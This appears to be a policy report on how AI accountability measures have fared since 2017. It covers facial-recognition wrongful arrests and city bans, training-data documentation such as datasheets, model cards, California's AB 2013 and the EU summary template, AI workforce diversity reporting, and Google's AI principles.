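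Police often have only poor images. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after facial recognition software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police then steered the victim towards identifying him. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken match, most of them of Black people. The true number is probably higher, since police don't always disclose that they used the software. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in their first five years of using it, and there is no published count of how many were mistaken.

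Careful rules don't always prevent wrongful arrests either. In New York, a specialist unit reviews every match, and officers may treat it only as a lead. Police still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him out of a photo lineup, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. A lineup is a weak check on facial recognition because the software selects people who look like the suspect, so a witness is likely to make the same mistake. Detroit police, who wrongly arrested Robert Williams, must now find other evidence before a lineup can include someone the software identified. The city agreed to this in 2024 to settle his lawsuit.

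More accurate software could lead to more wrongful arrests in total if police respond by searching far more often. Whether an innocent person goes to jail depends largely on which images police search with and what else they check before arresting someone.

### City bans and how police got around them

San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed that summer. AI Now called for a halt to its use in policing, schools and employment that December, too late to have caused these bans, but it had asked for strict legal limits a year earlier. Boston banned police use in 2020, and Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using the technology in public places.

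The Federation of American Scientists still listed the bans in San Francisco, Boston and Portland in 2026. But Virginia, which stopped local police from using facial recognition in 2021, allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and less than two years later let police use it again to investigate violent crimes.

Police have also worked around bans that remained in force. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring police forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had made at least five requests, none of which produced a match, and Austin's had received results from at least 13 searches. San Francisco's police department acknowledged that the requests broke the city's rules but faced no penalty.

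These are small numbers compared with the thousands of arrests in New York, so the bans probably did reduce searches by city police. But a city can't restrict federal agents, who can use the face-matching app Mobile Fortify on its streets. There is also no good evidence on whether the bans prevented wrongful arrests, because with only nine documented cases nationwide, most cities would have none with or without a ban. Bans may also leave some crimes unsolved, which is just as hard to measure.

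Some states restrict facial recognition without banning it. Maryland limits police searches to certain serious crimes and requires police to tell defence lawyers about the searches, while Montana and Utah require a warrant. Notifying the defence lets a defendant question the match, which a ban alone does not do if officers ignore it. Members of Congress have proposed a national moratorium on government use, but Congress has not enacted one.

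### Company pauses and withdrawn products

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the general facial recognition business. The same month, Amazon stopped offering its software to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

The commitments turned out to differ in strength. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft's condition remains unmet, and in 2024 its terms of service still barred American police from using its facial recognition. In 2023 IBM signed a contract to build a biometrics system for the British government that includes face matching, and said the work was consistent with its promise. Outsiders can do little to check such promises, because no law defines what the companies gave up or requires them to announce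 policy changes.

The pauses had a limited effect on police because other suppliers kept selling. Clearview is among the most widely used suppliers to American police, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The company says it has collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet. Official orders are more binding than voluntary pauses, but they can come late. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The company had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the order only prevented it from resuming.

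Two companies withdrew products that they said could infer more than identity from a face. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The privacy group EPIC had filed a complaint about the practice with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue said its own research had found that facial analysis added little to what it could predict from applicants' words, which it continued to score. AI Now had called for a ban on affect recognition in important decisions, and HireVue's change came close to that, but the company's explanation leaves it unclear how much the criticism influenced its decision.

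In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face software that inferred emotion, age and sex. Gender Shades had tested the sex classifier, and Microsoft had made it more accurate for darker-skinned women four years before deciding to retire it. Raji and colleagues had warned that labelling people male or female from their faces can exclude transgender and non-binary people even when the error rates are equal, and that correcting such software could make a harmful task seem acceptable.

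## Records of where training data comes from

Gender Shades showed that face software mislabelled darker-skinned women, but its researchers could not establish why, because the companies did not describe their training data. In its fifth recommendation of 2017, the AI Now Institute had called for standards to track such data throughout its life cycle. The institute also wanted social scientists to keep examining existing datasets for blind spots.

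Researchers designed the datasheet and the model card, the two documents that AI Now recommended in 2019. Both were voluntary, and many developers have never used them. The European Union and California have since required a summary of training data for some AI models.

### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The first draft circulated five months after AI Now published its list. AI Now's co-founder, Kate Crawford, was one of the paper's seven authors, so the recommendation and the design came partly from the same person.

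A datasheet has seven groups of questions. The table shows how a company might answer them for an invented set of voice recordings, sold for training speech recognition software:

| Group | Main questions | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, why, and who paid? | A phone company made and paid for it, to train dictation software for offices |
| Composition | What does it contain, whom does it represent, and what is missing? | 50,000 recordings of 1,200 employees; 70 percent are men; 48 people are over 60; accents not noted |
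| Collection | How and when did the makers gather the data, and did people consent? | Recorded in a quiet room in 2016; employees agreed to its use for dictation; they can't withdraw |
| Cleaning and labelling | How did the makers change or label the data, and did they keep the originals? | Contractors typed out each recording and deleted any they could not understand; no originals kept |
| Uses | What have people used it for, and what should they not use it for? | Used for dictation; not suitable for phone calls |
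| Distribution | Who can get it, and under what licence? | Any buyer; no resale |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and issues updates? | One engineer; no updates since 2018 |

Suppose a benefits office wants to use these recordings to train software for a pensioners' phone line. The datasheet would show that only 4 percent of the speakers are over 60 and that none of the recordings were made over a phone. The contractors may also have removed the strongest accents when they deleted whatever they could not understand. The employees agreed only to the use of their recordings for dictation, so the office might need their consent again. The datasheet would not show how often the finished software misrecognizes older callers' speech, which only a test can measure.

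Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. A datasheet therefore meets only part of AI Now's request. If another company mixed these recordings into a larger collection, the format would not ensure that the datasheet went with them.

The researchers tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. After consulting outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. This probably made companies more willing to answer, but it leaves readers to work out whether the data is lawful.

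By 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets internally. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that datasheets take time to write and can expose a company to legal risk.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model. Nearly all of them worked at Google. A card has nine sections:

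1. Model details, such as the developer, version and licence
2. Intended uses, and uses to avoid
3. Factors that may affect performance, such as age, skin type or lighting
4. Metrics, meaning how the developer measured performance
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Results for each group and for combinations of groups
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

The seventh section of a model card is for reporting error rates for each group, which Gender Shades had measured from outside the companies. An example card for software that detects smiles gives four error rates per group. Three of them correspond to figures in the dispute over COMPAS, so a buyer would not have to rely on a single figure the seller chose. In the example, the software's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

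Model cards can contain much less about training data. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a full description "may not be possible to provide in practice", for instance because the data is proprietary. In that case they asked for basic details, such as the mix of groups in the data. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty.

### How many datasets and models have a card

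Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, encourages users to document their uploads. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) covered all 24,065 datasets on the site on 16 March 2023 and analysed the documentation pages, called dataset cards, of 7,433 (31 percent). In these cards, 84 percent of the section titles matched those that the site's community recommends. A match shows that someone used the recommended template, but not that they wrote anything useful under the title.

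Models had a somewhat better record. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on the same site, which found that 44.2 percent of models had a card. The cards often departed from the guidelines in structure and content. Many uploads are probably experiments that nobody else uses, so these percentages may understate how well developers document the models people rely on.

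Existing records can also be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that traces the origins of datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70 percent of the time, and that more than half of the licence entries it checked were wrong. A developer who trusts such an entry might train a commercial model on data whose owner allows only academic use.

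### What the largest developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies that build large general-purpose models. A company gets one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses about how it builds, tests and distributes its main model. The figures below come from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

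| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the increase in 2024 came from the researchers asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each, so the index did change what they published. But most of the new information was about computing power, rules for users and the people hired to produce training data, and companies remained secretive about the data itself.

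The fall in scores in 2025 probably overstates how much companies retreated. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items and made others stricter, and only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14. Still, some information did disappear. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. Stricter items alone can't easily explain the new order, because all six companies were scored on the same ones.

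The scores on training data are low whatever happened in earlier years. The 2025 edition has 12 items on how a company acquired its data and five on the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages:

| Company | Acquisition of data | Properties of data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
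| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **31%** | **15%** |

Without IBM, the averages would be 25 and 8 percent. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, though the press has reported many data licensing deals. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to advertise its model. A model that has already seen the test questions can score well without being more capable, so published test scores are harder to trust without this disclosure.

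### Why developers withhold the information

Wan and colleagues argue that ongoing copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, since a list of sources would help copyright owners decide whether to sue. Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025, holding that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies.

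Companies also worry that disclosure would help competitors. In a lawsuit against California, xAI described training datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). xAI later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

Training data may include personal information or users' conversations, so privacy is a good reason not to publish it. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold the data's sources, because a company can name a source without revealing anything about the people in it.

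These pressures affect the whole industry, yet IBM disclosed everything about its data that the index covers. Wan and colleagues conclude that much depends on what each company chooses to do. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, the next two in the ranking. Business customers may care more than the general public about the legal risks of a model's data, which would give these companies a commercial reason to be open.

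### California's disclosure law

California passed a law known as AB 2013 in September 2024, and the first disclosures were due on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on their website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics it must cover:

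- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the kinds of data
- the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed
- whether the data includes material protected by copyright or other intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
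- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated

The law covers systems released as far back as January 2022. It exempts some systems used for security, aircraft or national defence, but has no exemption for small companies.

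The first summaries were vague. OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It said it began collecting data around 2018. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first summary was similarly general and that neither company gave details about particular datasets. An illustrator can't use these summaries to check whether a model was trained on her drawings, though she might learn which years to ask about.

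AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition, and its justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Popular AI's account, published on 30 November 2026, mentions no enforcement action.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It argued that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that the wording is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. California replied that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

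In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily than other speech. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

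California's defence of the law may limit what the state can later demand. Its lawyers say the burden is modest because the law requires only high-level descriptions. If the state then made developers name every dataset, xAI's trade-secret objections would be stronger.

### The EU's public summary

The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, but its separate duty to summarise training data is already in force. It applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and providers must use a standard form. The two laws compare as follows:

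| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Generative AI systems available to Californians | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| New releases | From 1 January 2026 | From 2 August 2025 |
| Older releases | Those since January 2022, from 1 January 2026 | From 2 August 2027 |
| Format | Twelve topics, in any form | Compulsory template |
| Enforcement | Probably through unfair competition law | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of annual revenue, since 2 August 2026 |

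The six-page form is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers use it to give general details about themselves, the model and its data, and then to describe each type of source: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, data from users, synthetic data and anything else. In the last part, they explain how they respected copyright owners' refusals and removed illegal content.

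Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* says that providers must publish the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model, and that the form requires less detail about licensed data. Providers state the amount of data only in broad size bands. Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* notes that this limits what any one summary can reveal.

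For the first few months, the largest developers published almost nothing using the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 that November, with only very brief descriptions of the training data. The duty was already in force, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies might be taking advantage of the delay.

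In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a document from Microsoft that resembled the form. They assessed these with up to 242 questions, scoring each answer one, half or zero and giving important questions more weight. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33 and 25 percent. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

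A high score means that a provider filled in the form clearly and completely. Nobody compared the answers with the actual training data. Some providers also score higher because they have little to report. Bria AI, which makes an image model, scored 87 percent for transparency partly because it said it used only licensed data, and the form has few questions about licensed data.

Publication increased as enforcement approached. Maynard later counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the time the AI Office gained its powers in August, a research group at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The group's latest total, in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80.

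Some of the growth reflects better searching. The Dublin researchers found summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, on separate pages that ordinary searches had missed. Maynard had listed Anthropic and Mistral as not having filed, either because the companies published later or because he also missed the pages. Photographers and novelists checking their rights will get little use from summaries that even specialists struggle to find.

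On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Accountability Lab says the office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries, but the office does not appear to have fined anyone yet. The Commission will not audit the content of the summaries, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts. A provider that left out an embarrassing source might escape notice unless an employee or a lawsuit revealed it.

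### What the records have changed

The new laws have changed what some companies publish. In late 2025 xAI shared no information about the data behind its models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Its California disclosure now names some of that data, though only in broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI published the disclosure while arguing in court that it should not have to, so the law is very likely the reason it did.

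There is much less evidence that records have led anyone to correct a model or a dataset. One of the example cards from Mitchell and colleagues describes software that rates how "toxic" online comments are. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Users complained, the developers worked on the fault, and the card shows better results for version 5. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that routine cards would expose such faults earlier, but this card recorded a correction that users had already prompted.

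The best-known withdrawals of datasets also began when people examined the data. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of labelled pictures, after two researchers showed that it contained racist and misogynistic labels. In December 2023 the German non-profit LAION took down LAION-5B, a list of billions of images used to train image generators, after Stanford researchers found that it included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version the following year. The researchers could find these faults because both datasets were public. A summary describing LAION-5B as "images from the public internet" would have been accurate, but it would not have revealed the links or given anyone a reason to look for them.

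### Whether a summary can support a check for bias

Gender Shades showed that outsiders can find out whether a system treats groups differently without seeing its training records. The records are useful afterwards, for working out the cause. If IBM had published the share of darker-skinned women in its training photos, the researchers could have compared that share with the error rate and seen whether the two were related.

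The compulsory summaries rarely contain such figures. California requires a developer to say whether its data includes personal information, but not whom that information describes. A reader could calculate from the invented datasheet that 4 percent of the speakers were over 60, but could not calculate any group's share from a summary that lists "public material" and "data from partners".

The EU's form has an optional field for more detail, which the developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, used to describe the regions and languages in their data, including Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. A Kashubian speaker could learn from this that the data includes some Kashubian, but would still have to test the model to find out how well it works in that language.

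Even a detailed breakdown by group would not reveal every cause of bias. The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied underrated Black patients' needs because its designers had trained it to predict costs instead of illness. More records of Black patients would not have fixed that. A datasheet lists the label or target for each record, and the entry "future cost of care" could have prompted a hospital to ask whether cost was a fair measure of need. Neither of the new laws would require that entry, because California's covers only generative AI and the EU's summary requirement applies only to general-purpose models.

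## Publishing data on who works in AI

The AI Now Institute's eighth recommendation of 2017 asked companies, universities and conferences to publish data on the participation of women, minorities and other marginalised groups in AI research and development. The institute complained that existing statistics mostly covered the technology industry in general. A company that publishes only the share of women in its whole workforce therefore hasn't met the request, because that figure includes sales staff and lawyers as well as AI researchers.

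### Whether designers' backgrounds shape their systems

AI Now argued that the assumptions of a system's creators "will necessarily shape" it, and that these creators were often white men with similar education. As evidence, it cited voice recognition that didn't "hear" women and AI assistants that failed to give information on women's health. These examples show that some products served women badly, but not that a more mixed team would have built better ones, because the cause could also have been the training data or a lack of testing.

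NIST's finding that some algorithms developed in Asia were equally accurate for Asian and white faces is just as ambiguous. It fits AI Now's argument, but the developers probably also had more photos of Asian faces to train on.

The three companies named in Gender Shades reduced their software's errors within months. Their workforces could not have changed much in that time, so existing staff were evidently able to correct the problem. But all three companies had been selling the software with those errors, and a different team might have looked for them sooner.

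A column in the Deccan Herald blamed a shortage of women for a chatbot voice that OpenAI demonstrated in 2024, which giggled at the company's male researchers and praised their outfits. This is only one product, and OpenAI may have chosen the voice for commercial reasons. A proper test would compare many teams with similar data and budgets to see whether mixed teams built systems with smaller gaps between groups. That would require much more detailed figures for each team than companies have published.

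### The company reports that stopped in 2025

For about ten years Google, Microsoft and Meta published diversity reports. According to SightsIn Plus, a business news site, the reports typically separated technical from non-technical jobs and gave figures by seniority. The closest category to AI work was "technical", which also covers engineers who work on email or advertising.

The reports did let outsiders follow a company's promises. In 2020 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set a goal of raising the representation of underrepresented groups in the company's leadership by 30 percent by 2025. Fortune (2025) took these figures from Google's reports:

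| Share of Google's leadership | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| Black employees | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Hispanic employees | 3.7% | 4.3% |

Google dropped its diversity hiring goals in February 2025, while the Trump administration was pressing government contractors to abandon such programmes. The diversity reports ended the same year. According to SightsIn Plus, Google published its last report in June 2024 and Microsoft in October 2024, while Meta's last figures were for 2022.

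Microsoft confirmed to ESG Dive (2025) that it would not publish a 2025 edition of its diversity report. Its communications chief, Frank Shaw, told HR Brew (2025) that the company had moved on to "stories, videos, and insights that show inclusion in action". The new formats don't replace the earlier reports, because readers can't calculate percentages from stories and videos.

Other large companies have also become more cautious about publishing diversity data, though many still publish some. ESG Dive reports that 21 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, removed or reduced diversity metrics or targets in their 2025 securities filings. *DEI in Transition* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that fewer companies than in 2024 disclosed the share of women in management and in the workforce, while reporting on minorities in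 the broader workforce held steady.

Google has stopped publishing figures on the sex and race of its staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published any.

### Seven years to obtain old federal filings

Since 1966, American companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have also had to file a yearly form, the EEO-1, with the government. It counts workers by sex, race and ethnicity in each of 10 broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

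The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, filed a freedom of information request for contractors' forms. The request reached the responsible office in August 2019, and in 2022 the center amended it to cover all federal contractors' forms for 2016 to 2020. Thousands of contractors objected, the Labor Department withheld their forms, and the center sued.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the forms on which contractors report employee counts did not fall under the exemption for trade secrets and commercial or financial information, according to the law firm Proskauer. Eric Loomis, by contrast, had been unable to see the COMPAS formula because it was protected as a trade secret. In February 2026 the US Department of Labor (2026) released 16,771 reports from 4,761 contractors that had objected.

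The released forms show very little about who works in AI. The newest are from 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The forms also group AI researchers with many other professionals, so even a current form would not show how many women a company employs in AI research. To meet AI Now's request, the government would have had to add a category for AI research.

### The proposal to end federal reporting

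On 21 July 2026 the EEOC, the federal agency that handles job discrimination and collects the form, voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement to file it. The proposal would also end similar requirements for unions, schools, universities and local governments.

Under the Constitution, government rules that classify people by race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The EEOC (2026) doubts that collecting data from every large employer, without any allegation of discrimination, meets that standard. It also says the form burdens employers and that it can request records when it investigates a complaint. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports might encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their staff (Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

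Twenty-two people testified at a hearing in August, and most opposed the proposal. Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, a sociologist who has used the data in dozens of articles, said that without it society would be "flying blind". Rachel Lee of Stand with Asian Americans said the form is the only federal source showing that Asian Americans fill many professional jobs but rarely reach top positions. Rachel Morrison, a former EEOC lawyer who supported the proposal, pointed out that the agency already investigates religious and pregnancy discrimination without such data.

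Employers' groups might have been expected to welcome less paperwork, but two of them defended the form. Savage and Olson (2026), in *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection*, report their evidence. David Fortney of the Institute for Workplace Equality said the EEOC had not identified one employer that used the data to discriminate, in 60 years of collecting it. Michael Eastman of the Center for Workplace Compliance described two companies that had found problems through their own figures:

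- At one company's factory, an employee referral programme kept producing a narrow pool of applicants and very similar hires.
- At the other, an odd pattern in promotions suggested that managers wrongly believed they could take race and gender into account.

The first example shows why waiting for complaints isn't enough. People who never heard about a job at the factory had no reason to complain. Similarly, applicants in New York seldom know that a hiring tool has screened them. The second example weakens Lucas's argument, because the data exposed the kind of discrimination she fears it encourages. Both examples come from an employers' association that did not name the companies, so they show how the data can be useful but not how often.

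The companies in these examples also learned from their own records, which they could examine without publishing anything. The argument for publishing is that workers, investors and journalists can then put pressure on a company that ignores what it finds.

The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule. But the filing portal did not open in May 2026 as expected, according to the law firm Littler (2026), so the collection of data for 2025 was already in doubt before the vote. State and local reporting rules remain in force. According to Fortune (2025), 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based in California, so a state law there could cover most of the industry without action by Congress.

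### What outsiders have measured instead

Most figures on AI staff come from outsiders who use job profiles or published research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, comes closest to what AI Now requested. Its database identifies people by what they have produced, such as papers, datasets and models, so it leaves out sales and office staff. In 2025 the database contained about 220,500 people in the United States, 27.65 percent of them women. Across the 21 countries shown, women's share ranged from 17.5 percent in Japan to 32.3 percent in Saudi Arabia. The data exclude China.

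Other sources count different people. *Has AI Failed Its Diversity Training?* (2023), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, covers jobs at American technology firms. Carrier Management (2026) reports LinkedIn's analysis of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, and WomenTech Network has compiled figures from many other studies. The Deccan Herald column's estimate for OpenAI comes from Glass.ai, a company that used machine learning to scan firms' websites and thousands of LinkedIn profiles.

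| People counted | Year | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI research doctorates, United States | 2024 | 17% | WomenTech Network |
| Staff developing OpenAI's technology | 2024 | 18% | Deccan Herald |
| AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries | 2026 | 27% | Carrier Management |
| AI roles at technology companies, United States | 2023 | 28% | Revelio Labs |
| AI authors and inventors, United States | 2025 | 28% | Stanford HAI |
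| AI professionals on LinkedIn, United States | 2025 | 34% | WomenTech Network |

Much of the variation probably comes from what counts as an AI job. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that men and women hold roughly equal numbers of data annotation jobs, which involve labelling training data and pay a median of $51,000. Women hold only 18 percent of jobs as "member of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Those jobs pay about $245,000.

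Suppose a laboratory employs 100 technical staff, 18 of them women, and 100 annotators, 50 of them women. It could truthfully report that women hold 34 percent of its AI jobs, although they hold only 18 percent of its technical jobs. AI Now did not define AI research and development, so a company could have followed its recommendation and still published the higher figure.

The LinkedIn data also show that company-wide figures are a poor guide to the makeup of AI staff. Axios reported that in 2025 women made up just over a quarter of new hires for AI roles in the United States, compared with half of new hires in other occupations. Women with AI backgrounds held 13 percent of executive positions in the AI industry, compared with about 19 percent for women in other industries.

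It is unclear whether women's share is growing. Revelio Labs reported in 2023 that it had been rising at American technology companies, but Stanford HAI found almost no change among authors and inventors since 2010 in nearly every country it covered. Both findings could be right, because someone can work in AI without publishing a paper or a model. The hiring figure gives little reason to expect fast progress, and if it covers the same jobs as LinkedIn's 34 percent, hiring at that rate would reduce women's share.

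Figures on race are harder to find because job profiles and author lists usually don't record it. Revelio Labs found that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented in AI jobs. Employers' own records on race would be far better than outsiders' estimates, but companies have stopped publishing them and the EEOC no longer wants to collect them.

### What British pay reports can show

Britain has required a related kind of disclosure since 2017. Every year, employers with at least 250 staff must publish the gap between men's and women's pay and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale, according to a report by the VOA, a British government agency.

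The clearest effect is that companies keep publishing. Google ended its voluntary diversity reports but still files pay gap reports in Britain. Google's *Binary Gender Pay Gap Report 2023/24* acknowledged that women were underrepresented in senior and technical jobs. In the 2025/26 report, Google blamed its remaining pay gaps on the same shortage. It said the hourly gaps were still shrinking but reported a mean gap of 43 percent in bonus and equity pay, in favour of men. The figures cover all of Google's British staff, so they don't show what happened in AI.

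Other companies have a mixed record. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, compared the pay gaps of 50 British technology firms with their 2021 levels. The gap had narrowed at 29 firms and had widened or stayed the same at the other 21. The payments company GoCardless cut its gap from 36 to 16 percent, while the gap at the food delivery company Just Eat grew from 3 to 15 percent.

This is weak evidence that disclosure works. If each firm's gap had been as likely to narrow as not, 29 or more of the 50 would have narrowed about one time in six by chance. The comparison also starts four years after the law took effect and includes no exempt firms. A better test would compare employers just above the 250-employee threshold with similar ones just below it, before and after 2017. If the gap narrowed more among the larger employers, the law would be the likely cause.

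Even a clear effect on pay would not show that publishing participation data brings more women into AI, because the pay gap can widen as women's share of staff rises. Suppose a laboratory employs 80 men and 20 women, and both groups earn an average of £50 an hour. It then hires 20 junior women at £25 an hour. Women's share of the staff rises from 20 to 33 percent, but their average pay falls to £37.50, which creates a pay gap of 25 percent. A laboratory judged only on its pay gap would have a reason not to hire those women.

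## Company ethics codes and who enforces them

AI Now's last two recommendations of 2017, on outside experts and on oversight of ethics codes, were about who has the power to stop an AI company's products, which workforce figures don't show. Campolo and colleagues wanted codes to cover more than the conduct of individual researchers and to hold powerful industrial, governmental and military interests accountable.

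Google has since tried most forms of internal oversight, including written principles, product reviews, an outside council and a team of ethics researchers, and military work has been the hardest test of them.

### Google's principles and product reviews

In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That June Google published seven principles, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI it would not pursue:

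- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though it could accept a material risk if the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The first item leaves Google to weigh benefits against risks, while the second is an outright ban, which outsiders can check more easily. Neither had an enforcer. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not specified how the company would be held accountable for following the principles.

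Google then built a review process. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked at new research and product ideas. They weighed benefits and harms, applied precedents and decided whether the project should go ahead. Google says the reviewers worked with in-house specialists in human rights and the social sciences, which gave people from outside computing a voice. It says a council of senior executives made the final decision on the hardest questions and on those that might affect several products.

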